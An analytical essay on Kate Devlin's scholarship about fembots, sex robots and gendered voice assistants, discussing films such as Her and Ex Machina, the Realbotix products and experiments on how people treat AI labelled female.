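# Kate Devlin on gender, fembots and cultural narratives of artificial intelligence

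## Kate Devlin's work and the study of stories about AI

Kate Devlin is a computer scientist from Northern Ireland and Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Society at King's College London. She studies how people react to technology, and her best-known work concerns sex robots. She argues that stories about artificial women express the same male fantasies and fears as the machines that companies sell as assistants or companions. The main text for this argument is "The Measure of a Woman: Fembots, Fact and Fiction", a chapter she wrote with Olivia Belton for the Oxford University Press volume *AI Narratives* (2020).

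A few terms recur in this work. An AI narrative is a story about intelligent machines that shapes what people expect of AI. It may come from a novel, film, newspaper or advertisement. A fembot is a robot or AI character that its makers present as a woman, in fiction or as a product; some scholars say "gynoid" instead. A voice assistant is software such as Siri or Alexa that carries out spoken requests. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance, whether or not its developer intended this. Gendering means giving a machine a name, voice, body or manner that leads people to treat it as male or female.

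The term "sex robot" suggests a more capable machine than the actual product. It refers to a humanlike doll with some moving parts and conversational software that a company sells, or a writer imagines, as a sexual partner. Devlin opened an essay for *The Love Makers* (2021) by insisting that "there are no sex robots". She wrote that there were only workshops in the United States and China where people fixed animatronic heads to the motionless bodies of life-sized dolls.

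### From archaeology to AI and society

Devlin completed her first degree, in archaeology, at Queen's University Belfast in 1997. She saw limited prospects in the field and went back to Queen's for a master's in computer science, which she finished in 1999. She combined the two subjects at Bristol, where she completed a doctorate in computer science in 2004. She made computer models of ancient sites such as Pompeii and tried to light them as their inhabitants would have seen them, by recreating old candles and lamps and analysing the spectrum of light from each.

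By her own account, Devlin then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Bristol's archaeology and anthropology department and, from 2006, twelve years in the computing department at Goldsmiths, University of London. There she moved into human–computer interaction, the study of how people use and respond to machines. By 2016 she was running a hackathon on sex technology and arguing in the media against a campaign to ban sex robots. In 2018 she left computing for the Department of Digital Humanities at King's, as senior lecturer in social and cultural artificial intelligence. King's made her a reader in 2021 and a professor in 2024.

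Her positions in 2026 mostly concern AI policy and public life. King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin* lists her as Chair-Director of the Digital Futures Institute, which connects technology research across the university, and as the King's lead on Responsible AI UK, a £31 million publicly funded research programme. She sits on the board of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, and on the College of Experts that advises the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

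Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, described herself as a tech optimist up to the point where she has to explain the dark side of AI to an audience. In the essay she attacks technological determinism, the idea that a technology simply arrives and society then adapts to it. She objects that this idea hides the people who made the decisions and makes their choices look inevitable. The same objection underlies her work on gender, because people chose to make robots look like pin-ups and can be challenged about that choice.

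### *Turned On*

Devlin published *Turned On: Science, Sex and Robots* with Bloomsbury in October 2018. She told the Evening Standard that she had never set out to become an expert on "such risqué forms of technology", and described the book's subject as the relationship between intimacy and technology. King's repeated these remarks in *Senior lecturer Kate Devlin publishes new book Turned On* (2018).

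Much of the first half of Devlin's book *Turned On* is history. Bill Capossere, who reviewed it in detail for Fantasy Literature, had not expected it to cover classical literature, but Devlin begins with ancient artificial lovers. In one Greek myth, Laodamia commissions a bronze likeness of her dead husband and takes it to her bed. The most famous story of this kind is Pygmalion's, which the Roman poet Ovid told in the *Metamorphoses*. Pygmalion, a sculptor disgusted by the women around him, carves an ivory woman more beautiful than any living one and falls in love with her. He prays to Venus for a wife like the statue, and she brings the statue to life and he marries her.

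Devlin keeps returning to the myth of Pygmalion. In Plutopia News Network's *Kate Devlin*, a podcast interview, she traced people's love for chatbots back to it. The myth suits her argument because Pygmalion rejects actual women and gets one made to his specification, who has no past and, in Ovid, no name. But the myth of Laodamia, who loved a bronze likeness of her husband, shows that the wish for an artificial lover was not exclusively male even in antiquity. Any claim about male fantasy therefore has to be about which stories people kept retelling and which products companies built.

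Devlin moves from the ancient world to clockwork automata, the robots of twentieth-century science fiction and an explanation of machine learning. About halfway through, she visits the Californian factory that makes RealDolls, expensive and highly realistic sex dolls, and meets Harmony, a doll with a face that moves and speaks. She had expected the exaggerated bodies to anger her, but she admired the craft and wrote, "I'm conflicted." The later chapters cover law, ethics and the effects such machines might have on their users and on everyone else, and Devlin asks why a sex robot should look human at all.

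Reviewers mostly liked the book but disagreed about what kind of book it was. AI and Faith's *Turned On* praised Devlin as "scrupulously even-handed", so much so that readers hoping for something racy would be bored. The science writer Mark Wolverton, in Undark's *The Brave New World of Sex Robots* (2019), enjoyed the humour and the technical explanations but said that Devlin tends, as she admits, to slip into "somewhat heavy-handed feminist polemics". In extracts collected in Book Marks' *Turned On*, Engineering & Technology magazine described the first half as familiar and the second as creative and open-minded, and The Times credited Devlin with humanising the makers and users of sex robots but found the book "a bit shapeless".

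Part of Wolverton's complaint is fair. He doubted that male objectification was the *only* reason sex robots so often have idealised female bodies. He offered no other explanation, but a reader can share his doubt without objecting to the feminism. Makers might copy the dolls that already sell, or the robots that audiences already recognise. Both habits may go back to male desire, but they would also lead people with no particular fantasy of their own to keep using the design.

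### The *AI Narratives* project

"The Measure of a Woman" came out of a larger effort to study stories about AI. In 2017 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, joined the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, to examine how people portray AI and the consequences of those portrayals. The Centre explained in *AI Narratives* that it started this work because the way people talk about a new technology can influence how it is developed and regulated and what the public thinks of it.

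The partners held four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018, with more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, historians, literary scholars, journalists, civil servants and film-makers. Devlin, then at Goldsmiths, presented at the first. The Royal Society published the conclusions as *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018).

On that account, the oldest known story of something like AI is in the *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE. Hephaestus, the god of smithing, has golden attendants who look like living maidens and have intelligence, voice and strength. The earliest intelligent machines in Western literature are therefore artificial women who work as servants. Many centuries later, Pygmalion's statue becomes his wife. Devlin's argument concerns the same two roles, assistant and companion.

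The Royal Society identified several habits in modern stories about AI. Writers give AI a human body and make the outcome either wonderful or catastrophic, and both the stories' creators and their characters come from a narrow range of backgrounds. AI is given a human body because people think of humans as the most intelligent animals and so picture intelligence as human, because they imagine machines doing human jobs, and because film needs actors. An actor's body is normally a man's or a woman's, and film-makers exaggerate its masculinity or femininity, as with the muscular killer of *The Terminator* or the conventionally beautiful Ava of *Ex Machina* (2014). In Lynn Hershman Leeson's film *Conceiving Ada* (1997), by contrast, the AI takes the form of a dog and a bird. Such exceptions are harder to fund because studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes.

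Similar patterns appear in marketing. The Royal Society cites an advertisement in which a mother sets up Alexa to coach the father before she leaves him alone with their child. The advertisement relies on the traditional division of labour, in which childcare is the mother's responsibility.

The editors Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon turned the workshops into the Oxford volume. Its sixteen chapters run from Homer to a computational study of film and television. They argue that stories about intelligent machines "form the backdrop against which AI systems are being developed" (quoted in a review by Henrickson, 2020) and against which people interpret and judge those systems.

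The evidence for that thesis's two claims is uneven. The claim about judging is fairly well supported. Most people know little about how AI works, so they fill in the rest from applications they have used and stories they have heard. The project's comparisons with other technologies also support the claim. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still holding the phrase against the industry decades later. The comparisons with genetically modified crops and climate change also concern public argument and policy.

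The claim about building is the one Devlin needs, and here the project had less to go on. Interviews and similar qualitative work, presented at the third workshop, indicated that science fiction had a significant influence on AI researchers and might contribute to the field's lack of diversity. The Royal Society listed a large survey to test this as work still to do. I would therefore

 treat the thesis as well grounded for audiences and, as of 2018, plausible for engineers.

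The Royal Society also had a different aim from Devlin's. When it announced the findings in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), it called for more varied portrayals of AI to secure public confidence in the technology. Devlin is concerned with how the portrayals affect women, a problem that would remain even if the public trusted AI completely.

The volume's contributors read stories about machines as stories about groups of people. Dihal's chapter, for example, connects robot uprisings with slavery, and she concludes that such plots reflect much older accounts of intelligent people whom others used as tools. Devlin and Belton read the female robot as evidence of what her creators expect of women. In *Relating with Social Robots*, a 2024 handbook chapter, Devlin made the general point that any study of how people interact with robots is really a study of people.

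Two limits of the volume carry over to their chapter. Henrickson wanted more attention to non-fiction, which matters for connecting films with products because advertisements and news reports link the two. The editors also covered only the English-speaking West. Japanese fiction more often presents AI as a friend or a tool, and its most familiar intelligent machine is Doraemon, a blue robot cat. *Imagining AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2023) later collected work on how other cultures picture intelligent machines. The products are more international than the scholarship was. Devlin's own examples include dolls from China and Gatebox, a Japanese device that projects an anime character as a holographic companion, and Hollywood alone cannot explain these.

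### Stories, design, use

Devlin's argument runs in three steps, and her essay in *The Love Makers* contains all of them in brief.

For centuries people have told stories about a perfect partner made to order, and films and newspapers have added the fembot who seduces men, replaces women or turns murderous. Devlin reads these stories as expressions of real anxieties: loneliness, the longing for an ideal companion, and the fear that women threaten a patriarchal society.

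Devlin observes that when developers build an artificial lover, they produce a "reductive and clichéd stereotype of a woman". She gives several causes. Audiences have watched many films about seductive fembots. Straight white men dominate Silicon Valley and assume that the user is like them. Manufacturers, who sell almost entirely to heterosexual men, start from the dolls that already sell. Any of these causes could produce the same doll without the others, so the doll alone is not enough to determine how much the films contributed.

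The last step is use, and Devlin does not share the usual alarm about it. People bond quickly with a machine that responds to them, even when they know it is only a machine, and they can bond with a chatbot that has no body if its replies are kind. The doll makers' websites advertise companionship more than sex. Some owners never have sex with their dolls, and most of those who form relationships with them speak of them with warmth and respect. Devlin asks what basis there is for objecting if somebody finds comfort this way and harms no one.

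The defence of fembot owners depends heavily on the claim that their attachment "harms no one". According to Henrickson's summary, Devlin and Belton hold that fictional fembots and real technology have together perpetuated harmfully narrow expectations of womanhood. If that is right, even a private and affectionate attachment to a fembot may help sustain a market that harms women in some way. Devlin can consistently defend the owner and criticise the manufacturer only if the harm comes from what companies choose to build and could be removed by changing the design.

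## What "The Measure of a Woman" says about female robots on screen

Devlin's argument begins with the content of stories about female robots, which she and Olivia Belton examine in "The Measure of a Woman". Sexualised female AIs had long been familiar in film and television while real sex robots were still prototypes. Devlin and Belton ask how these stories, and audiences' reception of them, influence what people expect of the real robots.

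*The Measure of a Woman* uses close reading to study a selection of science fiction films and television programmes. Close reading, which film scholars also call textual analysis, means breaking a film down into elements such as plot, performance, camerawork and sound to interpret it. Kidd (2023) uses the same method in *Imagining Artificial Intelligence as Sentient Synthetic Anthropomorphs and Their Possible Future Relations*, and describes its purpose as finding out how people in a particular culture and period make sense of the world. The evidence is an interpretation, which readers can check against the film.

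Devlin and Belton grant that some portrayals are "surprisingly nuanced", but object that female AIs on screen keep a stable gender even when they have no body. A program without a body has no sex, so its writers could leave its gender undefined or let it change. Part of the explanation is that people "read" artificial bodies through socially constructed ideas of race and gender, as Devlin and Belton write in a passage quoted by Jones (2025) in *Female Robots and AI in Science Fiction Cinema*. Jones adds that film-makers can rely on this habit, because viewers will accept a machine as female, without needing it to be human, if it has a woman's appearance, voice and body language.

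Devlin and Belton then argue that fictional and real fembots express the same regressive male fantasies. In these fantasies, the fembot is both a sexual outlet and a companion who assures a man that his feelings matter. They argue that a fear of powerful women underlies these fantasies, as does a fear that technology will exceed human abilities and escape control. A man who fears powerful women can imagine one built to obey him, but he then depends on a machine that might stop obeying.

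### Samantha in *Her*

Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) is a good film for testing these claims because its fembot has no body. The illustrative interpretation below draws on other critics and is not Devlin and Belton's own. Theodore Twombly writes intimate letters for other people and is going through a divorce. He buys an operating system whose makers promise that it "listens to you, understands you, and knows you". It calls itself Samantha, and he falls in love with her.

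The claim about stable gender fits *Her* very well. Samantha's gender begins as a setting, when Theodore chooses a female voice during installation. He asks whether she has a name only afterwards, and she has picked "Samantha" herself because she likes the sound. Stanford Rewired's *Transgender Robots* points out that when Theodore later describes the woman he is seeing as an operating system, he says "woman" with confidence, and "operating system" is the unfamiliar part. Samantha outgrows almost every human limit in the film but never changes her voice. Jonze also repeatedly gives her a body of sorts. Kidd argues that Scarlett Johansson's recognisable voice gives Samantha a physical presence, and in one scene a young woman offers to stand in for her so that she and Theodore can have sex.

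*Her* contains the sexual fantasy too. Slate (2014) describes a woman who stops kissing Theodore on a date to ask whether he will sleep with her and not call back, because at her age she has to worry about men wasting her time. He retreats to Samantha, they have sex, and the screen goes dark. Slate's critic allowed that Jonze might be using the darkness deliberately, to present Samantha as a screen for the audience's erotic and romantic fantasies, but still could not find a "she" in the film, meaning a woman who is a subject and not an object.

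Validation matters more to the plot than sex does. Samantha starts out as an assistant who sorts Theodore's email, proofreads his letters and makes dinner reservations, and his love grows out of being served. Santa Clara University's *Servant or Lover?* compares her docility with Alexa's and Siri's, and notes that her developers do not seem to have intended her as a companion. Other fembots have a similar temperament. *A New Breed of Sex Robots and Sex Dolls* cites Joi, the digital girlfriend in *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), whose advertisements promise "Everything You Want to See, Everything You Want to Hear". In the television series *Humans*, the robot Anita says she is better than real women because she never gets anxious or depressed. MovieMaker concludes that such stories are less about lust than about getting intimacy without its complications.

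Jonze is aware of the problem. Theodore's ex-wife tells him that he always wanted a wife without having to deal with anything real, which is close to the feminist criticism of the film. By the end, Samantha is talking to 8,316 other people and in love with 641 of them. She then leaves with the other operating systems for somewhere Theodore cannot follow. Paula Murphy, of Dublin City University, interprets this departure as a move beyond matter.

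Samantha exceeds Theodore's capacities and escapes his control, as Devlin and Belton would expect, but she does so without malice. The fear of powerful women is harder to find. Theodore's date and his ex-wife make demands on him, but he could want to avoid those demands without fearing a woman's power.

### The fembot who breaks her programming

That fear is more obvious when the robot turns violent. Devlin had already made the connection in her essay for *The Love Makers*, and she was blunter in her interview with Plutopia News Network. She said that female robots in science fiction tend either to be "incredibly subservient" or to break their programming and go rogue, in "a cautionary tale about what happens if feminism gets out of control". On this interpretation, the programming represents the duties that society expects of women, and the killer is the same character as the servant after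 she has refused them.

Critics had found this combination of fears in much older films. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor builds a robot double of Maria, a woman the workers trust, and the double incites them to wreck the machines their city depends on. *Female Robots in Flux* (2024) describes the critic Andreas Huyssen's view that the robot embodies men's fears of both women and technology, and that both fears involve a desire for control and anxiety about losing it. Devlin and Belton add the claim that real fembots express the same fantasies as fictional ones.

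However, machines that film-makers present as male also escape control. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a man's voice and kills most of the crew. Gabriel Recchia studied the subtitles of more than 100,000 films for the volume's last chapter. Henrickson reports that he found the word "control" was common in references to AI, often because humans or machines were losing it. A fembot that escapes control is therefore weak evidence that anyone was thinking about feminism.

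Comparing male and female robots is more informative. Jones does this with Ava, from *Ex Machina*, and the title character of *Chappie* (2015), a police robot with a male voice. Both fight for their freedom and win, and both of their creators die. Chappie proves that he is conscious through his thinking and his choices, and people see him as a marvel and a threat. Only Ava has to be desirable to get free, because she must attract the man who is testing her and then manipulate him. The comparison supports a narrower claim than Devlin's, that gender explains how Ava escapes better than it explains why she wants to.

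*M3GAN* (2022) is a harder case because the person who wants an obedient machine is a woman. Gemma, a roboticist, builds a lifelike doll to look after her orphaned niece, read to her at bedtime and make sure she washes her hands. Dame Magazine's *Even AI Robots Don't Want to Submit to the Patriarchy* (2025) describes the doll as partly a wife for Gemma, and says both the horror and the fun come from servants and mothers who refuse to stay in their places. M3GAN's rebellion fits Devlin's pattern, but the fantasy behind her is a working guardian's wish for childcare.

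Women on screen also want artificial companions. Devlin mentions "Be Right Back", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a bereaved woman obtains a robot copy of her partner and cannot accept it as him. In *I'm Your Man* (2021), one of the films discussed in the Independent Social Research Foundation essay *When Humans Connect With Post-Humans*, a woman tries out a male robot designed to be her ideal partner. Male fantasies may still have shaped most fembots, but these examples show that a wish for a made-to-order companion is not enough to identify a story as misogynistic. A critic also has to look at how the companion behaves and whether she is allowed to want anything.

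### Chosen films and larger surveys

Close reading of selected films can show that a pattern exists and how it works, but not how common it is, since a critic interested in seductive fembots will naturally choose films that contain them. Scholars also tend to choose the same films. Henrickson complained that contributors to *AI Narratives* repeated one another's examples, such as *Blade Runner*. Recchia's much larger collection avoids this problem, but it consists of subtitles, which record only words and not how an actor's body is filmed.

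Jones's study falls between the two in scale, covering 80 live-action films from the United States and Britain. Jones includes AIs without bodies as well as robots that look like women. She excludes cyborgs, who begin as humans, and artificial beings that are grown rather than built, such as the newer replicants in *Blade Runner 2049*.

Jones's taxonomy concerns the sexual and romantic roles that film-makers give these characters. The "perfect" woman category includes duplicates, mass-produced women, sex-bots and robots who refuse sex. The artificial girlfriend category covers love between two artificial characters as well as love between a robot and a human. The taxonomy also includes artificial mothers and guardians, and "sexy killing machines", who are either avengers in stories about rape or deadly seductresses.

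Much of this agrees with Devlin and Belton. The sex-bots correspond to the sexual outlet, the girlfriends to companionship, and the killers to the fear of powerful women. But the mothers do not fit easily into either male fantasy, nor does a robot who loves another robot.

Jones also describes a change over time that the word "regressive" could obscure. In the British comedy *The Perfect Woman* (1949), an inventor builds Olga to match his idea of female perfection, and she explodes after hearing the word "love". Film-makers typically destroyed artificial women who rebelled. In films closer to 2023, the rebels more often survive, and the audience is meant to think they deserve to. *Gender Imaginaries in Sci-Fi and Real-Life AI* describes a less encouraging trend, with robots embodied as women in traditional roles becoming noticeably more common since the 1970s. Both trends could be real, since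 female robots can become more common while those who rebel survive more often.

If Jones is right, Devlin's "cautionary tale" describes *Metropolis* better than it describes many recent films, because a film that encourages viewers to side with its fembot is an odd warning against feminism. Critics can read the same fembot differently, though. The introduction to *Artificial women* dwells on Ava's trickery, while Jones emphasises that she is a captive whose maker plans to deactivate her even if she passes his test. The survey also follows only female-presenting robots, so it cannot show that the change is specific to them. Fictional robots in general may have become more sympathetic. Jones notes that the male-presenting C-3PO in *Star Wars* and Sonny in *I, Robot* are often passive and obedient too.

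Reviewers of the Oxford volume gave "The Measure of a Woman" little space. Henrickson summarised it in two sentences without assessing it individually, and another reviewer only called it insightful. Later scholars have cited it for particular points. Besides Jones, Kidd cites it on the tendency to portray AI as more humanlike and autonomous than it is.

### Whose hopes, and whose suffering

The editors Cave and Dihal have proposed a more general scheme for stories about AI. As Kidd summarises it, they analysed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a corresponding fear:

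- AI might make people immortal, but at the cost of their identity.
- It might free them from work, but make them obsolete.
- It might fulfil their desires, but alienate them from one another.
- It might give them power over others, but turn against them.

Feminist scholars have since added gender to this scheme, tracing it from older stories about female automata to Siri and Alexa. The "people" in the scheme have no particular sex, but in most of the films above the machine is presented as a woman and fulfils a man's desires. Alienation then becomes Theodore's preference for Samantha over his date, and the uprising becomes the rogue fembot. Freedom from work also looks different if the work is housework that a wife used to do unpaid. Devlin and Belton's account is, in effect, a gendered version of the last two pairs. The hope of immortality has less to do with fembots, although "Be Right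 Back" comes close to it.

Cave, Dihal and a colleague also used the scheme to survey the British public. According to Kidd, only immortality and a life free of work made people more excited than concerned; the fulfilment of desires did not. This is consistent with Devlin and Belton's view that the fembot is a male fantasy rather than a universal one, but it doesn't show how many men share that fantasy.

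Other feminist criticism concerns the sympathy that fembots attract. Ava and the robots of *Westworld* and *Humans* are trapped and mistreated, and viewers want somebody to rescue them. According to this criticism, people assume that a machine understands them because they understand it. They recognise the familiar role of the lovable, vulnerable wife who needs a man's protection, and infer that the machine has a mind and can suffer. Colonial societies reserved this role for white, middle-class women and used their protection to justify violence against colonised people.

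"The Measure of a Woman" takes its main real-world example from a sex doll also called Samantha. After its maker, Sergi Santos, showed it at a festival in Linz in 2017, he said visitors had mounted and soiled it. He described this as molestation, and newspapers in several countries repeated the description. The paper contrasts this concern for a doll with the disbelief that many human victims of sexual violence face.

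More sympathetic characters may therefore not solve the problem Devlin and Belton describe. A wronged and intelligent Ava is an improvement on Olga, but she may also encourage people to attribute feelings to any product with a woman's face. The argument is more convincing about why people might pity a doll than about whether that pity does harm. The newspaper reports do not show that anyone who felt sorry for Samantha cared less about women as a result.

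## How robots and voice assistants come to be designed as women

Devlin explains how stereotypes get from stories into products mainly in "while (alive) {love me;}", her essay for *The Love Makers*. She treats seductive fembots in films as only part of the explanation and starts with engineering. The robots that already do useful work look nothing like people, and nobody designed them to be desirable. Factories use mechanical arms, homes have disc-shaped vacuum cleaners, and bomb-disposal robots are heavy blocks on caterpillar tracks.

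The one practical advantage of a human shape is that a robot would fit in easily with doors, stairs, shelves and tools, which people built to suit their own bodies. But walking, balancing, picking things up and touching with the right pressure are extremely hard for a machine, and expensive to develop.

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the "uncanny valley", the idea that people empathise with a machine that has human attributes, but that it repels them once it becomes almost indistinguishable from a person. It may remind them of a moving corpse, and mismatched signals, such as lips out of time with speech, may also disturb them. Devlin admits that the experimental evidence is inconsistent. She also cites a less hopeful theory, the "uncanny wall", which holds that people get better at spotting the mismatches as the technology improves, so developers may never make a machine that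 passes for human.

These difficulties make a humanlike body an expensive choice, which matters to her argument about gender. A company that wanted to sell friendly conversation could sell a chatbot instead. Devlin gives a cultural explanation for the choice. In a keynote abstract in the International Congress on Love & Sex with Robots' *Abstract booklet*, she wrote that centuries of narratives prime people to imagine the perfect artificial companion, resulting in the difficult and expensive task of "recreating ourselves in a reductive form".

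That accounts for the human shape better than for the female one. Devlin attributes the female shape to the films, to straight male developers who assume that users are like them, and to the dolls that already sell. The developers' assumption explains less about dolls than it seems to, because most buyers are straight men. It would explain more about voice assistants, which companies sell to everybody.

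### From sex doll to "social robot"

The best-documented part of the account is that these robots developed from sex dolls. Andrew Kiguel, chief executive of the American manufacturer Realbotix, told The Robot Report that Matt McMullen, who created RealDoll, "started adding mechanics and AI into the [sex] dolls", so the body came before the AI. The Irish Times' *Robot love* described the early Harmony as a robotic head for $8,000 to $10,000 that could tilt, blink and talk in a soft Scottish accent. A silicone body with posable joints cost at least another $6,000. Kiguel says RealDoll is about 25 years old, so Samantha in *Her* and Ava in *Ex Machina* are too recent to have inspired the original doll, although much older fembots might have.

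Devlin's claim that there are no sex robots depends on how "sex robot" is defined. The reference entry *Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* (2021) lists five models, including a male one called Henry, and says that companies had sold some of them since 2018. But it describes all five as dolls with very limited AI and interactive features, so it agrees with Devlin about what the machines can do. Devlin thinks the male versions sound "tokenistic at best".

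The hardware has improved only slightly since then. Masterson and Robert (2025), in *Rebranding Sex Robots*, studied 86 press releases, videos and web pages by or about Realbotix. They found that the robots can move their arms and faces but cannot stand or walk on their own. A full-body model costs $175,000. The conversational software has improved much faster since Harmony, because Realbotix can now combine its own system with other companies' AI.

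The customers have changed as well. Kiguel's company took over RealDoll's parent in July 2024, adopted the Realbotix name and began to promote its products as social robots for museums, nursing homes and theme parks. Its flagship, Aria, is still a woman, although a company that sells to museums would have good reason to vary the body if private buyers' sexual taste were the only reason for making it female. Keeping the female body may simply be the cheapest option, because Realbotix still relies heavily on the technology of its sex robots, including the removable face.

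Marketing adds a personality to the body. Devlin quotes slogans such as "your perfect companion" and "stay intimate; fall in love". *Guys and Dolls* (Devlin and Locatelli, 2020) examined this more closely at Realbotix, analysing its website and a chat forum and interviewing people involved in making and buying the products. Makers and customers shared an ideal of intimacy and affection, and sexual gratification played only a minor role. One owner, Dean, wanted the public to know that love dolls "are not just for sex!"

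The interviews are stronger evidence than the website. Masterson and Robert point out that talk of intimacy may be a way to reduce the stigma attached to sex, which both companies and owners have reason to want. Even so, the promise of companionship affects the design. A product that offers affection needs an attentive, caring manner, which is as much a stereotype of women as the body is. Locatelli later noted in *Rethinking 'Sex Robots'* that research on the advertising and design of these products had covered silicone dolls and robots but paid little attention to other forms of femininity.

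Devlin has also written about inequality in AI that does not depend on anyone's fantasy, in her chapter "Power in AI: Inequality Within and Without the Algorithm" in *The Handbook of Gender, Communication, and Women's Human Rights* (2023). *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) cites a 2023 work of hers, probably this chapter, among its sources for the point that algorithms often encode existing systems of inequality. A product can become sexist in this way without any designer wanting it to.

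Her postscript to *The Routledge Handbook of AI and Literature*, "Luddites, literature, and LLMs", defends the method. According to King's College London's *New handbook explores the future of literature in the AI era* (2025), she argues that understanding AI requires several disciplines, with the study of literature and media at the core. Film studies and literary criticism let researchers question whose voice a machine imitates, but it takes historians and social scientists to find out what an engineer took from a film.

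### Voice assistants

Devlin mentions voice assistants only briefly in the 2021 essay. She says that worries about objectification and privacy apply to them as well as to robots, and that people accept a virtual companion more readily than a doll because voice assistants already carry out their commands. She thinks the stereotype remains even without a body, and writes that there is "still no escaping the gendering". She cites *The Smart Wife* (2020) by Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, who make a more detailed case against Siri and Alexa than she does. They use "smart wife" for devices that do the domestic and caring work women have traditionally done.

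Siri's female voice is more likely to come from its job than from the causes behind female sex dolls, because Siri was not developed from those dolls and its users are not mainly straight men. Reminders, messages and appointments are a secretary's work, and companies may have expected customers to find a woman's voice natural in that role.

Siri and Alexa historically defaulted to feminised voices, according to Trinity College Dublin. *Gender Imaginaries in Sci-Fi and Real-Life AI*, a June 2026 article by Sofia Moratti and three colleagues, describes how Apple and Microsoft changed their assistants over time. Apple launched Siri in 2011 and added a male option two years later. In 2022 it gave American users Quinn, a voice it presents as gender-neutral and based on a recording of an anonymous LGBTQ+ person. Microsoft had named Cortana after a sexualised character in the *Halo* video games.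 It gradually dropped the fembot associations, announced Cortana's end in 2023 and replaced it with features including Copilot, which doesn't have a woman's name.

Moratti and colleagues also report that Siri's default voice is now male. That is doubtful, because in 2021 Apple began asking English-speaking users to choose a voice when they set up a device, instead of giving them a female one. Either way, the most famous female default has gone, and they attribute the change to criticism from scholars and activists. They warn against reading this as steady progress, because genderless voices remain niche.

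### Experiments on gendered machines

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) tested whether a machine's gender changes how people treat it. They recruited 402 people in the UK to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Players scored 70 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected, but a player who defected against a cooperator scored 100. Participants met a new partner in every round. In the eight main rounds, a label described the partner as a human or a bot and gave a gender or none. The partners were not real, and a computer made their choices at random.

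Participants also predicted what each partner would do, so the researchers could tell whether those who defected were being cautious, because they expected the partner to defect, or exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate.

| Partner's label | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Exploitation as share of defections | Exploitation as share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 48.6% | 20% |
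| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 18.4% | 11% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 22% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 36.7% | 19% |

The last two columns combine human and AI partners, and the final one is the rate of defection multiplied by the share of defections that were exploitative. Bazazi and colleagues emphasise the finding that participants who defected were most likely to be exploiting their partner when that partner was a female AI. But few people defected against female partners, so across all choices participants exploited them about as often as partners with no gender and slightly less often than non-binary ones. They exploited male partners less often because they seldom trusted them to cooperate. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that making a bot female, rather than leaving it without a gender, exposes it to more exploitation.

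People cooperated with a female AI 55% of the time, compared with 48.5% for an AI without a gender. This difference suggests a commercial motive for designing AI as female. A company that wanted cooperative customers might do so without holding any view about women.

The advantage can disappear when the machine has authority. Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, put 556 American adults into teams of three to identify a robber among five cartoon suspects. The researchers gave each team a fictitious manager, described as human or AI and as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager supposedly chose the team's "best player" to receive an extra 50 pence, but the winner was random. Participants rated the manager from 0 to 10 on trustworthiness, competence and fairness, and on whether they would work with a similar manager again.

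Before the game, ratings averaged around 7 and gender made little difference. Winners then raised their ratings, most of all for male managers. Losers generally lowered theirs, most steeply for female AI managers. Among men, ratings differed significantly between types of manager on all four measures.

The pattern is suggestive, but the groups were small. If they were about equal in size, only about 30 losing men rated each type of manager. The researchers also compared each group of losers with people who had won under a male human manager. Ratings were significantly lower on every measure for female AI managers, but also for female humans and for AIs of unspecified gender, so some of the penalty may come from being an AI. Both experiments also used brief online encounters with labels or pictures, which are very different from giving orders to Alexa for years.

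### Do films cause the designs?

None of these experiments shows why designers model robots and voice assistants on women. Designers may have taken the idea from fiction, fiction and products may both reflect a society that expects women to serve, or companies may be following their customers' preferences.

Moratti and colleagues argue that fiction and products are closely connected. They compare today's assistants with *The Stepford Wives* (1975), in which the men of a wealthy Connecticut suburb murder their wives and replace them with obedient robot doubles. The film drew on feminist arguments of its time about housework and men's control of women's bodies. They also make the comparison with the 2004 remake, in which the wives are former business leaders who rebel and win. Their framework is the "situated imagination", the idea that people's social circumstances limit what they can imagine.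 *Gender Imaginaries in Sci-Fi and Real-Life AI* presents the compliant voice assistant as a return of the robot wife.

Voice assistants do resemble the wives in *The Stepford Wives*, but this does not show that the film influenced their design. If imagination depends on society, the same division of labour could have produced both. The film would also be an odd source for a design, because it is a horror film about men who want such wives.

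Their best evidence is Replika, a companion app that borrows openly from films. When the researchers tested it in 2025, it prompted them to choose Joi from *Blade Runner 2049*, Samantha or Ava as the model for their companion. Although they had signed up as a non-binary person over 55 interested in learning and career development, the app showed them pictures of fembots. When they asked for a non-binary companion, the options included "Retro housewife".

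Yet Replika's history suggests that films alone do not explain these designs. Its makers launched it in 2017 as a way for users to train a digital copy of themselves, said that it was "not a dating app" and explicitly distanced it from *Her* and *Ex Machina*. The company had changed its mind by 2025, but the films were the same, so something else must have caused the change. Moratti and colleagues accept that the company may have chosen whatever was easiest to sell, and that the users' part in the change is uncertain. The characters came from films, but the company may have used them because of demand.

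Cortana is a clearer case of fiction entering a product, since Microsoft took the name and the original character from a game. A chatbot voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's may be another. Johansson, who played Samantha in *Her*, said that OpenAI had asked her to voice its system and that she had declined. OpenAI said the voice belonged to a different actress. The University of Galway treats the dispute as an example of the exploitation of women's voices without consent.

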